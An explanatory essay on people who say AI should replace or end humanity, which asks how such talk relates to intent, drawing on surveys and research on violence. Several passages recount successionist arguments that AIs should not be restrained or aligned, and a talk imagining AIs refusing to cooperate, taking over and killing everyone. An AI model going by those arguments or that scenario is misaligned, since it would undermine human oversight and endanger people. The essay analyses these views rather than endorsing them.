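# Support for Human Extinction by AI: Whether Those Who Voice It Would Harm Others, and How to Tell Talk from Intent

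## What do people mean when they say AI should end humanity?

Support for human extinction by AI is the view, or at least the statement, that it would be good, acceptable or deserved for AI to end humanity. People who voice it include a Turing Award winner, employees of large AI companies, philosophers who think existence contains too much suffering, and ordinary social media users in a dark mood. Their statements sound alike but often mean very different things, and only some are relevant to whether the speaker would ever hurt anyone.

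The subject was mostly confined to science fiction until companies set out to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Many of those who work on it think it might kill everyone. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco's AI circles constantly discuss the odds of extinction, and that many put them at 10 percent or higher. Most of them want to avoid extinction. A few do not, or say they do not, and no study has followed such people to see what they do later.

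### AI as the rightful heir

The most organised form of support is successionism, the view that AI should or may rightly replace humanity as its heir. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take their place. Sigal Samuel, who reported on the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), defines successionists as people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. They conclude that it is wrong to restrain AIs, or even to align them, which means getting them to act on human values.

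Faggella made the case by comparing consciousness, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. He asked why we should insist on the old torch if AI could carry the flame further and experience bliss that people cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

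Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Attendance is weak evidence of belief (Carson attended too), and the organisers let Samuel name only the keynote speakers. Attendees' views differed widely in conversations over drinks afterwards. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought the human spirit would live on in AIs even without a merger, because they had learned from human text, and said he was "okay with it" "on the cosmic level".

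Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most famous person associated with the view, though the public knows his opinion mainly through other people's recollections. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing, at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the remark from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who named this camp the "cheerful apocalyptics". According to a New York Times account, Page predicted that people would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Tegmark and Musk have both warned publicly about uncontrolled AI, so the evidence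 on Page comes largely from people who disagree with him.

Richard Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, the method of training a machine by reward, and received the Turing Award in 2025. In one talk, he imagined AIs that refuse to cooperate, take over and "kill us all", and then asked the audience, "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares quote the talk at length in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Sutton has been milder in interviews. He told Price that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. He told Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was "not the point", because understanding and consciousness could continue without "meat humans".

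Effective accelerationism, a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, wants advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is closer to indifference about human extinction than to a wish for it. Commentators disagree about how many people hold any of these views. Samuel denies that successionism is a fringe position. Price, in the passage that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, calls it niche but says it "includes influential believers". Both may be right if the group is small but influential.

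Much of this support is conditional, as the arguments against successionism show. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, would like humanity to create minds greater than its own one day. They deny that a superintelligence built in a hurry would be such a mind, because it might feel nothing and would probably use the galaxy's resources for a goal of no value to anybody. Faggella's case depends on the successor being worthy, so a successionist who shared that forecast would have a reason to oppose the machine that others assume he wants. Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, could imagine taking either side. He was more or less fine with a future of robots and cyborgs who make art and remember their human forebears, but thought it would be catastrophic if an unconscious machine turned the galaxy into paperclips. He also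 wrote that he would be most willing to accept AI successors if they did not take over "by force".

People also change their minds. Shapiro (2026) begins *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* with "I used to believe this", but still calls the arguments compelling and complains that the socially acceptable response is to declare everyone who makes them deranged.

### What the word leaves out, and what it does not cover

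Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term covers only those who would build independent AIs and let them displace humanity, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many technologists reject that plan and instead want to become posthuman themselves, by radical enhancement or by copying their minds into computers. If those posthumans then took over the world, biological humans would still disappear. Torres therefore counts both camps as pro-extinctionist, and worries that journalists who write only about successionists lead readers to think nobody else in Silicon Valley holds such a view.

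The objection has force, but it conflates what people want with a forecast of what their plans would lead to. Torres separates creating posthumans from replacing humanity with them, and calls wanting the first without the second the "coexistence view". Torres finds this view implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who take up space and resources. That may be right, but it would mean that people who hold the view are mistaken about where their plans lead, not that they want humanity to be replaced. Torres's example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written about digital minds and who, Torres concedes, would probably never say in public that the species should die out. A transhumanist voices support for extinction only by saying that the disappearance of biological humans would be good or acceptable.

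People can even mean different things by "human." The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word for any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. On that usage, such machines could replace *Homo sapiens* without human extinction. Two people can therefore both say "we must avoid extinction" even if one of them would be content for *Homo sapiens* to die out.

A third position, which critics call handoverism, is easy to confuse with support for extinction. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI control over its future. People would survive in comfort but no longer make the decisions. Teslo, who attacks the idea, distinguishes it from wanting humanity to end, which Teslo thinks is uncommon. One of Teslo's informants, who builds AI at a large company,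 said handover was "not my preferred outcome" but saw no way around it.

Musk's remarks over twelve years show how hard it is to tell a prediction from a wish. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then goes idle. In April 2025 Musk repeated the prediction without expressing regret. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, reads the second post as resigned and somewhat awed. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

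Many readers took this fifteen-word post as a declaration, though it was too short to settle what Musk wanted. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects several reactions, including that of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) noted that he was still warning about AI risks. In an interview two months later, which appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that humans might be only a bootloader but that he was on the human team, and that ideally a superintelligent AI would watch over people.

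Hesitation is even harder to interpret. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel stalled and said that the question had many others implicit in it. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) connects the hesitation to Thiel's hopes for a radical transformation of the human body, which is a reasonable guess. But when Douthat then asked plainly whether humanity should survive, Thiel answered "Yes."

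### Those who want no heir

Successionists value intelligence and want more of it in the universe, whereas philosophical pessimists believe the harms of conscious life outweigh its benefits. Their best-known modern position is antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) defends it by arguing that pain and pleasure are asymmetric. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Benatar concludes that never existing is always better. If everyone accepted the argument and stopped having children, humanity would die out in little more than a century without anyone having to kill.

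Promortalism goes further and holds that it is better to be dead than alive. Benatar rejects this view. He argues that death harms a person who already exists, so his argument against creating new lives does not justify ending existing ones. Efilism, an online movement, extends similar pessimism to all sentient life, including animals.

Pessimists have sometimes looked to technology as a way to end life. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann urged civilisation to pursue science until it found a way to extinguish life everywhere, though he could not specify how. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a superintelligence that understands human suffering better than we do and concludes, out of kindness, that we would be better off not existing. Metzinger offered this as a thought experiment, though someone else might read it as something to hope for.

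Misanthropes condemn how humans behave. Environmental misanthropes object to the harm humans do to other species and nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, under the motto "May we live long and die out", and rejects any method that causes suffering or cuts lives short. Moral misanthropes point to war and cruelty and conclude that humans deserve extinction. People who hold these views may see AI as a punishment for humanity, or as a replacement that would do less damage to the planet.

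Much of what people say involves no theory. Someone who writes "let the machines finish us off" after a bereavement or a year of bad news may be describing how life feels that week. But there is no sharp line between despair and doctrine. In the December interview, Musk recalls reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche at about twelve and advises against it because they easily lead a child into nihilism and depression.

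Some people are joking. When IBM's computer Watson beat Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Jennings adapted a line from *The Simpsons*, writing under his last answer that he, for one, welcomed our new computer overlords. Taken literally, he was supporting machine rule, but the audience laughed.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, which explains why someone can call extinction good and still be appalled by killing. Going extinct is the event or process in which people die, or stop having children, until none are left, and being extinct is the condition that follows. Similarly, a person may fear a painful death without dreading no longer existing.

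Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or premature death. People disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad. Some philosophers, including Torres, think extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a species that freely chose to stop having children would do nothing wrong. Others think it would also be bad because all the happiness, art and science of the future would never exist. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, but by Torres's account, most of them would still regard a catastrophe that kills billions as an atrocity. Their own premises give them reason to, since a pessimist who objects to life because it contains suffering has no reason to welcome the most suffering ever inflicted at once. Benatar distinguishes "dying-extinction" from "killing-extinction" and considers only the first permissible.

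Very few people have advocated omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group of the 1990s, did, calling humanity a cancer and urging others to exterminate it.

Successionists fit this scheme less neatly. They favour a world populated by AIs instead of people, and several of them say little about how the handover would happen. Alexander's condition about force rules out a violent takeover, but Sutton, in his talk, imagines the machines killing everyone and still asks whether that would be so bad. The scheme also has a general weakness, because someone who judges only by totals, and thinks the final state would be enormously better, could decide that it outweighs a terrible transition. Benatar and most of the others avoid this conclusion because they hold a separate belief, that nobody may take people's lives without their consent.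 It matters a great deal whether a particular supporter holds that belief. Some evidently do not, such as the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025, who had called himself a promortalist.

### From opinion to act

Between the opinion and an act of violence lie several steps, which a ladder of six rungs can keep apart.

| Rung | What it means | Why the next rung does not follow |
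|---|---|---|
| 1. Thinking extinction good | The person judges that a world without humans would be better. | Someone can prefer the end state and reject every available way of reaching it. |
| 2. Accepting it | The person would not object if it came. | People resign themselves to many things they do not want, their own deaths included. |
| 3. Wishing for it | The person wants it to happen. | A wish costs nothing, and the wisher can leave the event to machines, nature or chance. |
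| 4. Being willing to help | The person would contribute, given an opening. | Willingness stays hypothetical until the person settles on an act, and many would balk at a real one. |
| 5. Intending to act | The person has a settled aim to do a harmful act personally. | Resolve does not supply weapons, skill or access. |
| 6. Being able to act | The person has the means. | This is the top rung, and it does not lead back down: pilots and surgeons have the means to kill and no wish to. |

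People can reach a higher rung without passing through the lower ones. Teslo's informant had accepted the end of human control without thinking it good, and someone can want to hurt strangers without any opinion about whether humanity should end. Intent, on the fifth rung, means intent to do some harmful act, not necessarily to destroy humanity. Hardly anyone could attempt to destroy humanity, but a person who wants everyone gone might still attack a few people within reach. The fourth rung is complicated for successionists because they may see ordinary work at an AI company as help, and any harm from that work would not involve an attack on anyone.

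Judging by their quoted words, Sutton and the researcher on the balcony are both on the second rung, and Faggella is on the first and perhaps the third. Verdon, who wants to speed AI up "even at the expense of humanity", as Samuel puts it, may be on the fourth, if building computers counts as helping. None of them has expressed an aim to injure anyone. The Gaia Liberation Front did call for killing, but it called on other people to do it.

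An opinion about a future event differs from a threat. Someone who says "It would be fine if AI replaced us" is predicting or approving of something that another agent might do, at no particular time, to everyone including the speaker. Someone who makes a threat announces what they themselves will do, and to whom. American law makes a similar distinction. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court described a true threat as a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. A statement can be repellent, sincere and influential and still fall well short of that description. But the person making it may intend violence without saying so, so the words alone cannot show where a speaker falls between talk and intent.

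## How many people say they want humanity destroyed, and how many mean it?

Nobody knows how many people want AI to end humanity, because no pollster seems to have asked a representative sample. Pollsters mostly ask what people expect from AI and what they fear. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Their answers don't show whether any of them would welcome that harm.

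*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), an online survey that accompanied Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, is the closest thing to a direct question about whether people want humanity destroyed. Tegmark asked readers whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's twelve possible futures they preferred. In one of those futures, AIs replace humanity but give people a graceful exit, so respondents could choose something close to successionism. But all 14,866 respondents had chosen to take a survey about a book on AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people want.

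*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of attitudes toward extinction in general, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. On the whole, they considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. A small minority could hold the opposite view without changing that result. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a proposal for a study of public attitudes, raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. We have to look for evidence about such people in surveys of related wishes, especially the wish to see society destroyed.

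### The need for chaos

The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed the need for chaos scale while studying why people spread hostile political rumours. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Several are about institutions, such as the claim that we cannot fix them and need to tear them down. Others, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things", have no political content. The statement closest to our subject describes fantasising about a natural disaster "wiping out most of humanity" so that a small group of people can start again.

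Someone can agree with that statement without supporting extinction, because some people survive the disaster and the respondent may well imagine being one of them. A successionist could honestly disagree with it because no worthy heir replaces humanity, and so could an antinatalist, because the survivors would presumably have children. The disaster is also natural, so respondents can agree without imagining themselves doing harm.

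The theory behind the scale also gives reason to doubt that high scorers want extinction. The scale's developers think that need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel that society has pushed them aside, and that these people see disorder as a chance to gain status. Someone who wants status needs other people to remain alive, because status is relative to others.

Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), gave the scale to 12,250 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in December 2018 and January 2019. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents by similar patterns of answers, and found four groups. The table shows each group's size by country and its average agreement, from 1 to 7, with two of the statements.

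| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Disaster "wiping out most of humanity" | "Destroying beautiful things" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.48 | 1.29 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.70 | 4.14 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.09 | 6.57 |

Rebuilders tend to agree that we should tear institutions down and start over, but they take almost no pleasure in destruction. In an interview for Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux said that Rebuilders "want society to start over, but they don't want to hurt people". People in the High Chaos group agree with every statement on the list, most strongly with the one about beautiful things.

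This is probably true of most Rebuilders, but the survey supports it only in part. Their average answer on the disaster that kills most of humanity was 3.48, slightly below the midpoint of 4 and so toward disagreement, but far above the Low Chaos group's 1.30. Some of them must have agreed, or at least not disagreed. A person can apparently be drawn to a fresh start without thinking much about the billions of deaths that come before it.

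It is harder to judge how many people in the High Chaos group meant what they said. Arceneaux and colleagues distrust the Medium Chaos group and mostly set it aside, because its members chose the midpoint on other scales as well and, in the US and UK, tended to admit that they do not take surveys seriously. But the seven statements are all worded in the same direction, so anyone who ticked "strongly agree" for every one would land in the High Chaos group, whatever they thought.

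Answers to other questions in the same survey add to the doubt. In both the US and the UK, High Chaos respondents agreed more than Low Chaos respondents with all six policy statements the researchers analysed, including a halt to all further immigration and the claim that the death penalty is never justified, two views that do not usually go together. This pattern would appear if some members of the group agreed with whatever they read. However, a group of malcontents from across the political spectrum might produce a similar pattern, and several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

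The differences between countries call for similar caution. YouGov ran the surveys in the US and UK, where the High Chaos group made up 5 and 3 percent of respondents. Another company recruited the respondents in Canada and Australia, where the group made up 10 and 8 percent. The gap seems at least as likely to come from different numbers of careless respondents in the companies' panels as from real differences between the countries.

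Two later surveys help narrow the range. In one, YouGov surveyed 1,600 Americans for the University of Delaware between 27 February and 5 March 2025, using four of the seven statements, including the one about the disaster. In an article that Asia Times republished, Dannagal Young and Arceneaux report that fewer than 20 percent agreed "strongly" or "somewhat" with each statement, and that less than 15 percent of Americans tend to score high overall. Scores were highest among people under 40, those with less education and those who paid the least attention to politics. The 20 percent figure is an upper limit for all four statements, including a fairly mild one about rebuilding institutions, so it does not mean that a fifth of Americans want mass death.

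In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) translated the statements and gave them to 817 German speakers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The average answer to the disaster statement was 1.60 out of 7, and at least half the participants chose 1, the strongest disagreement. Three-quarters of the sample averaged below 2 across the seven statements.

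None of the 817 German-speaking Prolific users averaged more than 5.29. The High Chaos group in the four-country survey averaged about 6.1, and if that group were even as common among German speakers as in Britain, where it made up 3 percent, roughly 25 of the 817 should have answered that way. The sample may have scored lower because Prolific users are not a cross-section of the public, or because German speakers differ. But two-thirds of the participants were men and their average age was 34, which should have raised the scores, because Arceneaux and colleagues found chaos-seeking more common among men and the young. The result fits the suspicion that careless answers inflated the High Chaos group, though one sample cannot prove it.

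Most people's answers were fairly stable, so carelessness does not explain all of them. When 681 of the German speakers answered the statements again, about 20 days later on average, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The study also found that the wish to rebuild and the enjoyment of destruction are separate tendencies that often occur together, with a correlation of 0.64. Bertrams and Krispenz count the disaster statement as part of the wish to rebuild, which is another reason not to assume that everyone with that wish is gentle.

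### What the link with violence amounts to

High scorers tend to be more favourable to political violence. Among the German speakers, need for chaos correlated at 0.48 with how far people justify political violence, and at 0.35 with "radicalism intention", a measure of willingness to support illegal or violent action for a group they feel close to. Psychologists would call both correlations large, but need for chaos accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in how far people justify political violence and 12 percent of the variation in radicalism intention. Many people who score high on need for chaos therefore score low on one or the other of these measures.

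One of the statements on justification that people agreed with is that physical force is sometimes the only way to stop a bad government. Many peaceful people believe that, and may be thinking of a historical dictatorship. One of the statements on radicalism intention is that the respondent would continue to support an organisation that fights for their group's rights even if it "sometimes resorts to violence". On the ladder in the previous section, agreeing with this is closer to accepting violence than to intending it.

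More importantly, these correlations are between self-reports. Participants filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, and nobody checked whether any of them had ever hurt someone or later did so. The four-country survey has the same limit. High Chaos respondents rated themselves more likely than Low Chaos respondents to join an illegal protest in the next few years, by 2.8 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the US and 0.9 in the UK, after adjusting for demographics, personality and ideology. But these ratings are only people's predictions of their own behaviour, and illegal protests include sitting down in a road.

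### Welcoming the end of the world

Matthew Billet and colleagues asked about the end of the world itself in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), a survey of more than 3,400 people in the US and Canada. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of their national sample of 1,409 Americans believed the world would end within their lifetime. Expecting the end is different from wanting it, but the researchers also measured whether people think the end will ultimately be good or bad, which they call emotional valence.

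Some people do think the end of the world will be good, many of them for religious reasons. In several traditions, the end of this world is the start of a better one. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats others find distressing if they believe they have a role to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. A believer who looks forward to the Last Judgement expects humanity, or the saved part of it, to go on in another form. So it would be a mistake to count everyone with a high valence score as a supporter of extinction.

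Expecting the end does not generally make people passive, either. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, participants who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action against threats such as climate change and pandemics. Those who thought that God controls the end were less likely to support preventive measures. Successionists who see AI's arrival as the next stage of cosmic evolution may resemble this second group, because they too think a larger process determines what happens and will turn out well. Billet and colleagues did not study successionists, however.

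### Why polls overstate rare attitudes

Suppose a poll asked people outright whether they would like AI to wipe out humanity, and 2 percent said yes. The share who meant it could be much smaller, because when hardly anyone holds a view, mistaken answers from a small fraction of everyone else can outnumber the sincere ones.

If 50 of a poll's 10,000 respondents sincerely want humanity to end, and 3 percent of the other 9,950 answer at random because they are bored or in a hurry, about 299 people answer at random. If half of those choose "agree", they add about 149 false supporters. The poll then shows 199 people in favour, or 2 percent, three-quarters of whom answered at random. In general, the poll will show *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *a*, where *p* is the sincere share, *c* is the share of the others who answer carelessly, and *a* is the chance that a careless answer is "agree".

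These figures are invented, but changing them shows why rare attitudes are so much harder to measure than common ones.

| Sincere supporters in 10,000 | Others who answer at random | False supporters | Poll shows | Share of "support" that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 149 | 2.0% | 75% |
| 0 | 3% | 150 | 1.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 4% | 200 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 120 | 21.2% | 6% |

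With 3 percent of respondents answering carelessly, the poll barely distinguishes a population with 50 sincere supporters from one with none. If 4 percent answered carelessly, the poll would show the same 2 percent support without any sincere supporters. The same carelessness hardly matters when a fifth of the population holds the view. A larger sample does not help, because the number of careless answers grows in proportion.

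Some sincere supporters will hide their opinion or click the wrong box, but there are only 50 sincere supporters in all, too few to offset the random clickers who "agree". People who choose the most outrageous answer for fun inflate the count further, since almost all of them will "agree", whereas only some of the random clickers do.

There is a very similar mismatch in research on political violence, where surveys had found that between 8 and 40 percent of Americans supported it, but researchers counted only 48 incidents in 2019. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues tried to explain the mismatch with four survey experiments on 4,904 people. The first began two days after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when we might expect support to have been unusually high.

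Westwood and colleagues objected to how earlier researchers had recorded answers. A common question asked how far people felt it was justified for their party to use violence, with five options from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted the last four as support. Someone choosing at random would have appeared to support violence 80 percent of the time. To check who was paying attention, Westwood and colleagues had participants read a short news story about an attack and then asked which state it had happened in. In one study, 31 percent got it wrong. If nobody supported violence but 31 percent answered at random, the old question would show about 25 percent support (0.31 × 0.8).

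When surveys asked about specific acts, offered better answer options and analyzed attentive respondents separately, the typical estimate of support for violence fell to 2.9 percent, from 18.5 percent in earlier surveys. Careless answers had also made the links between support for violence and other characteristics look about four times as strong as they were. They could likewise inflate the link between need for chaos and support for violence, since someone who agrees with everything will score high on both. This should be a smaller problem in the German study, which excluded only eight people for failing an attention check or admitting that they had not been serious, though some other careless participants probably remained.

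Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, who had designed the question about parties, were not persuaded. In *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022), they argue that the name of a state is a trivial detail in a 100-word passage. Aggressive people pay less attention and are also more likely to endorse violence, so removing everyone who fails the check may discard sincere answers. They also point out that violent answers in their own surveys ranged from 1 percent, when they asked people whether they had been physically aggressive in politics, to 80 percent, when they asked about the violence of the American Revolution, a range that inattention alone could hardly produce.

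This is a fair warning for anyone counting supporters of extinction, since a person who despises humanity might not bother to read a questionnaire carefully. But Westwood and colleagues answered it in their *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason* (2022). Besides discarding inattentive respondents, they had calculated how high support could be under generous assumptions about what those people really thought, and the limit was 6.86 percent. Another team, using a different attention check and different questions, had also found that inattention and general wording push the estimates up.

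Vague survey questions mislead even attentive people. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University had an AI interviewer ask people why they had said yes to standard questions about political violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), published by the university's democracy institute, IDEA, reports that most of the yes answers came from misunderstandings. Some respondents had taken "force" to mean legal pressure, and others had thought of soldiers acting as police or of historical struggles abroad. Support fell after the questions were clarified, but opinions also became more polarised, so the interviews may have changed some minds as well as correcting misunderstandings.

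A question about AI replacing humanity would be even easier to misread. Many people would take "replace" to mean taking jobs, and others might think of a merger with machines or of distant descendants who no longer look like us. To get a useful answer, pollsters would have to state that every living person would die, ask whether that would be good, and then ask separately whether the respondent would help to bring it about. They would also need to include statements both for and against extinction, so that people who agree with everything aren't counted as supporters. They would have to interview respondents again some weeks later, because a person in a depressed mood may mean the answer that day but not afterwards.

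Until someone runs such a poll, the available surveys justify only a rough judgement. The High Chaos figures of 3 to 10 percent probably overstate even how many people sincerely want to see society destroyed. The share who sincerely want no humans left must be smaller still, because most of the statements on the scale do not mention killing anyone. That share could still be above zero, and half a percent of American adults, the proportion in the worked example, would be more than a million people.

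Someone can also sincerely want humanity destroyed and still be far from willing to act on it. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (2025) defined violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, and asked separately whether people thought it justified and whether they would use it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (2026), which also draws on a nationally representative American survey, found that most respondents rejected political violence outright, and that most of those who endorsed it were unwilling to take part themselves.

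## How often are violent words and wishes followed by violent acts?

To find out how often people act on violent words and wishes, researchers have to follow people over time, or start with violent people and look back at what they had said and thought. Surveys can only measure how many people say they are willing to use violence. Researchers have studied several groups in these ways, though never supporters of extinction by AI, and the rates vary widely. Fewer than 1 percent of people with violent political opinions seem ever to act on them. Among Australians convicted of threatening to kill someone, 44 percent were convicted of a further violent offence within ten years.

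### Intending to act and acting

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Sheeran had earlier pooled ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies that compared what people said they intended to do with what they later did. The average correlation was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in behaviour.

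Most of the mismatch between intentions and actions comes from people who intend to act and don't. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, Sheeran found that a median of 47 percent of people with an intention failed to act on it, while only 7 percent of people without one acted. A stated lack of intention was therefore fairly reliable, but it may not be for violence, because someone who is planning an attack has a reason to deny it.

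Experiments show an even weaker link. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), also by Webb and Sheeran, combined 47 experiments that strengthened some participants' intentions and compared their later behaviour with that of a comparison group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36.

Some intentions fail for ordinary reasons. People forget, miss the right moment, neglect to prepare, or have second thoughts when the time comes. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 percent of healthy young adults forgot what they had meant to do after a five-second delay. Planned attacks can fail for the same reasons, and an attacker must also overcome fear of prison or death and, usually, a strong reluctance to hurt people. The figure of one half comes mainly from studies of legal and socially approved behaviour,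 so it is probably too high for violence.

People are more likely to act on an intention if it is specific and stays the same over time. "I hope it all burns", typed on a bad evening, may be neither. Announcing an intention can make action less likely. If the intention is part of an identity the person wants, and other people notice it, the person may feel that they already have the identity and don't need to act. Someone known online as an enemy of humanity might be satisfied with that reputation, although nobody seems to have tested this with violent intentions.

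Most supporters of extinction have not announced any intention to hurt people, so these rates apply only to the few who have.

### Fantasies of killing

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked 760 American undergraduates to describe the last time they had thought about killing someone. According to *Do Humans Have Evolved Homicide Mechanisms?* (2023), 79 percent of the men and 58 percent of the women reported at least one such fantasy. In a later study of 5,000 people, led by David Buss of the University of Texas, the figures were 91 percent for men and 84 percent for women (*Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes*, UT Austin, 2005). The participants included 375 murderers, too few to explain the high rates.

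These figures cover a whole lifetime, and a single angry thought is enough to count. A long-running study of children who started school in Zurich in 2004 asked about the past month instead. The University of Cambridge, where the criminologist Manuel Eisner works on the study, reports that about 25 percent of 17-year-old boys and 13 percent of girls had fantasised about killing someone they knew. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,555 of the same participants and found that violent thoughts became less common between the ages of 17 and 24. But those who had more than their peers at 17 also tended to have more at 20 and 24.

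A rough calculation suggests that fewer than 1 in 100 people who fantasise about killing someone ever do it. In the early 1990s the United States had about 10 homicides a year for every 100,000 people, a rate that would produce 600 killings per 100,000 people over 60 years of adult life. Across both sexes, about 68 percent of the students had fantasised about killing someone, which would be 68,000 people out of 100,000. The calculation assumes that a different person committed each killing and that every killer had fantasised about it first, and both assumptions can only raise the estimate.

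Still, Eisner and colleagues cite studies in which people who mentally rehearse aggression are more likely to be violent, including in the general public, psychiatric patients and convicted offenders. They also note that murderers, terrorists and school shooters have often been preoccupied with grievance and revenge for a long time. A persistent preoccupation is probably more worrying than a passing thought, but this evidence doesn't show how many preoccupied people become violent. In Neuroscience News' *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize*, Eisner said that an earlier Zurich study of bullying and violent fantasies had not examined whether the fantasies lead to violence.

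The students' fantasies were usually about a particular person who had threatened or humiliated them and whom they could probably have found. Someone who writes "let the machines finish us off" has no particular victim in mind and does not imagine doing the killing. In this respect the students had come closer to violence than most supporters of extinction have, yet almost none of the students will ever have killed anyone.

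### Radical opinions and radical acts

Terrorism researchers used to describe radicalisation as a staircase or a conveyor belt, on which people adopt extreme ideas and then move on to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, replaced this with two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel personally obliged to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and being high up in one does not put them high up in the other. Their restatement of the model, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*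 (2026), still separates opinion from action.

McCauley and Moskalenko support the model with polls in which at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That would be about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had taken part in jihadist action. They conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

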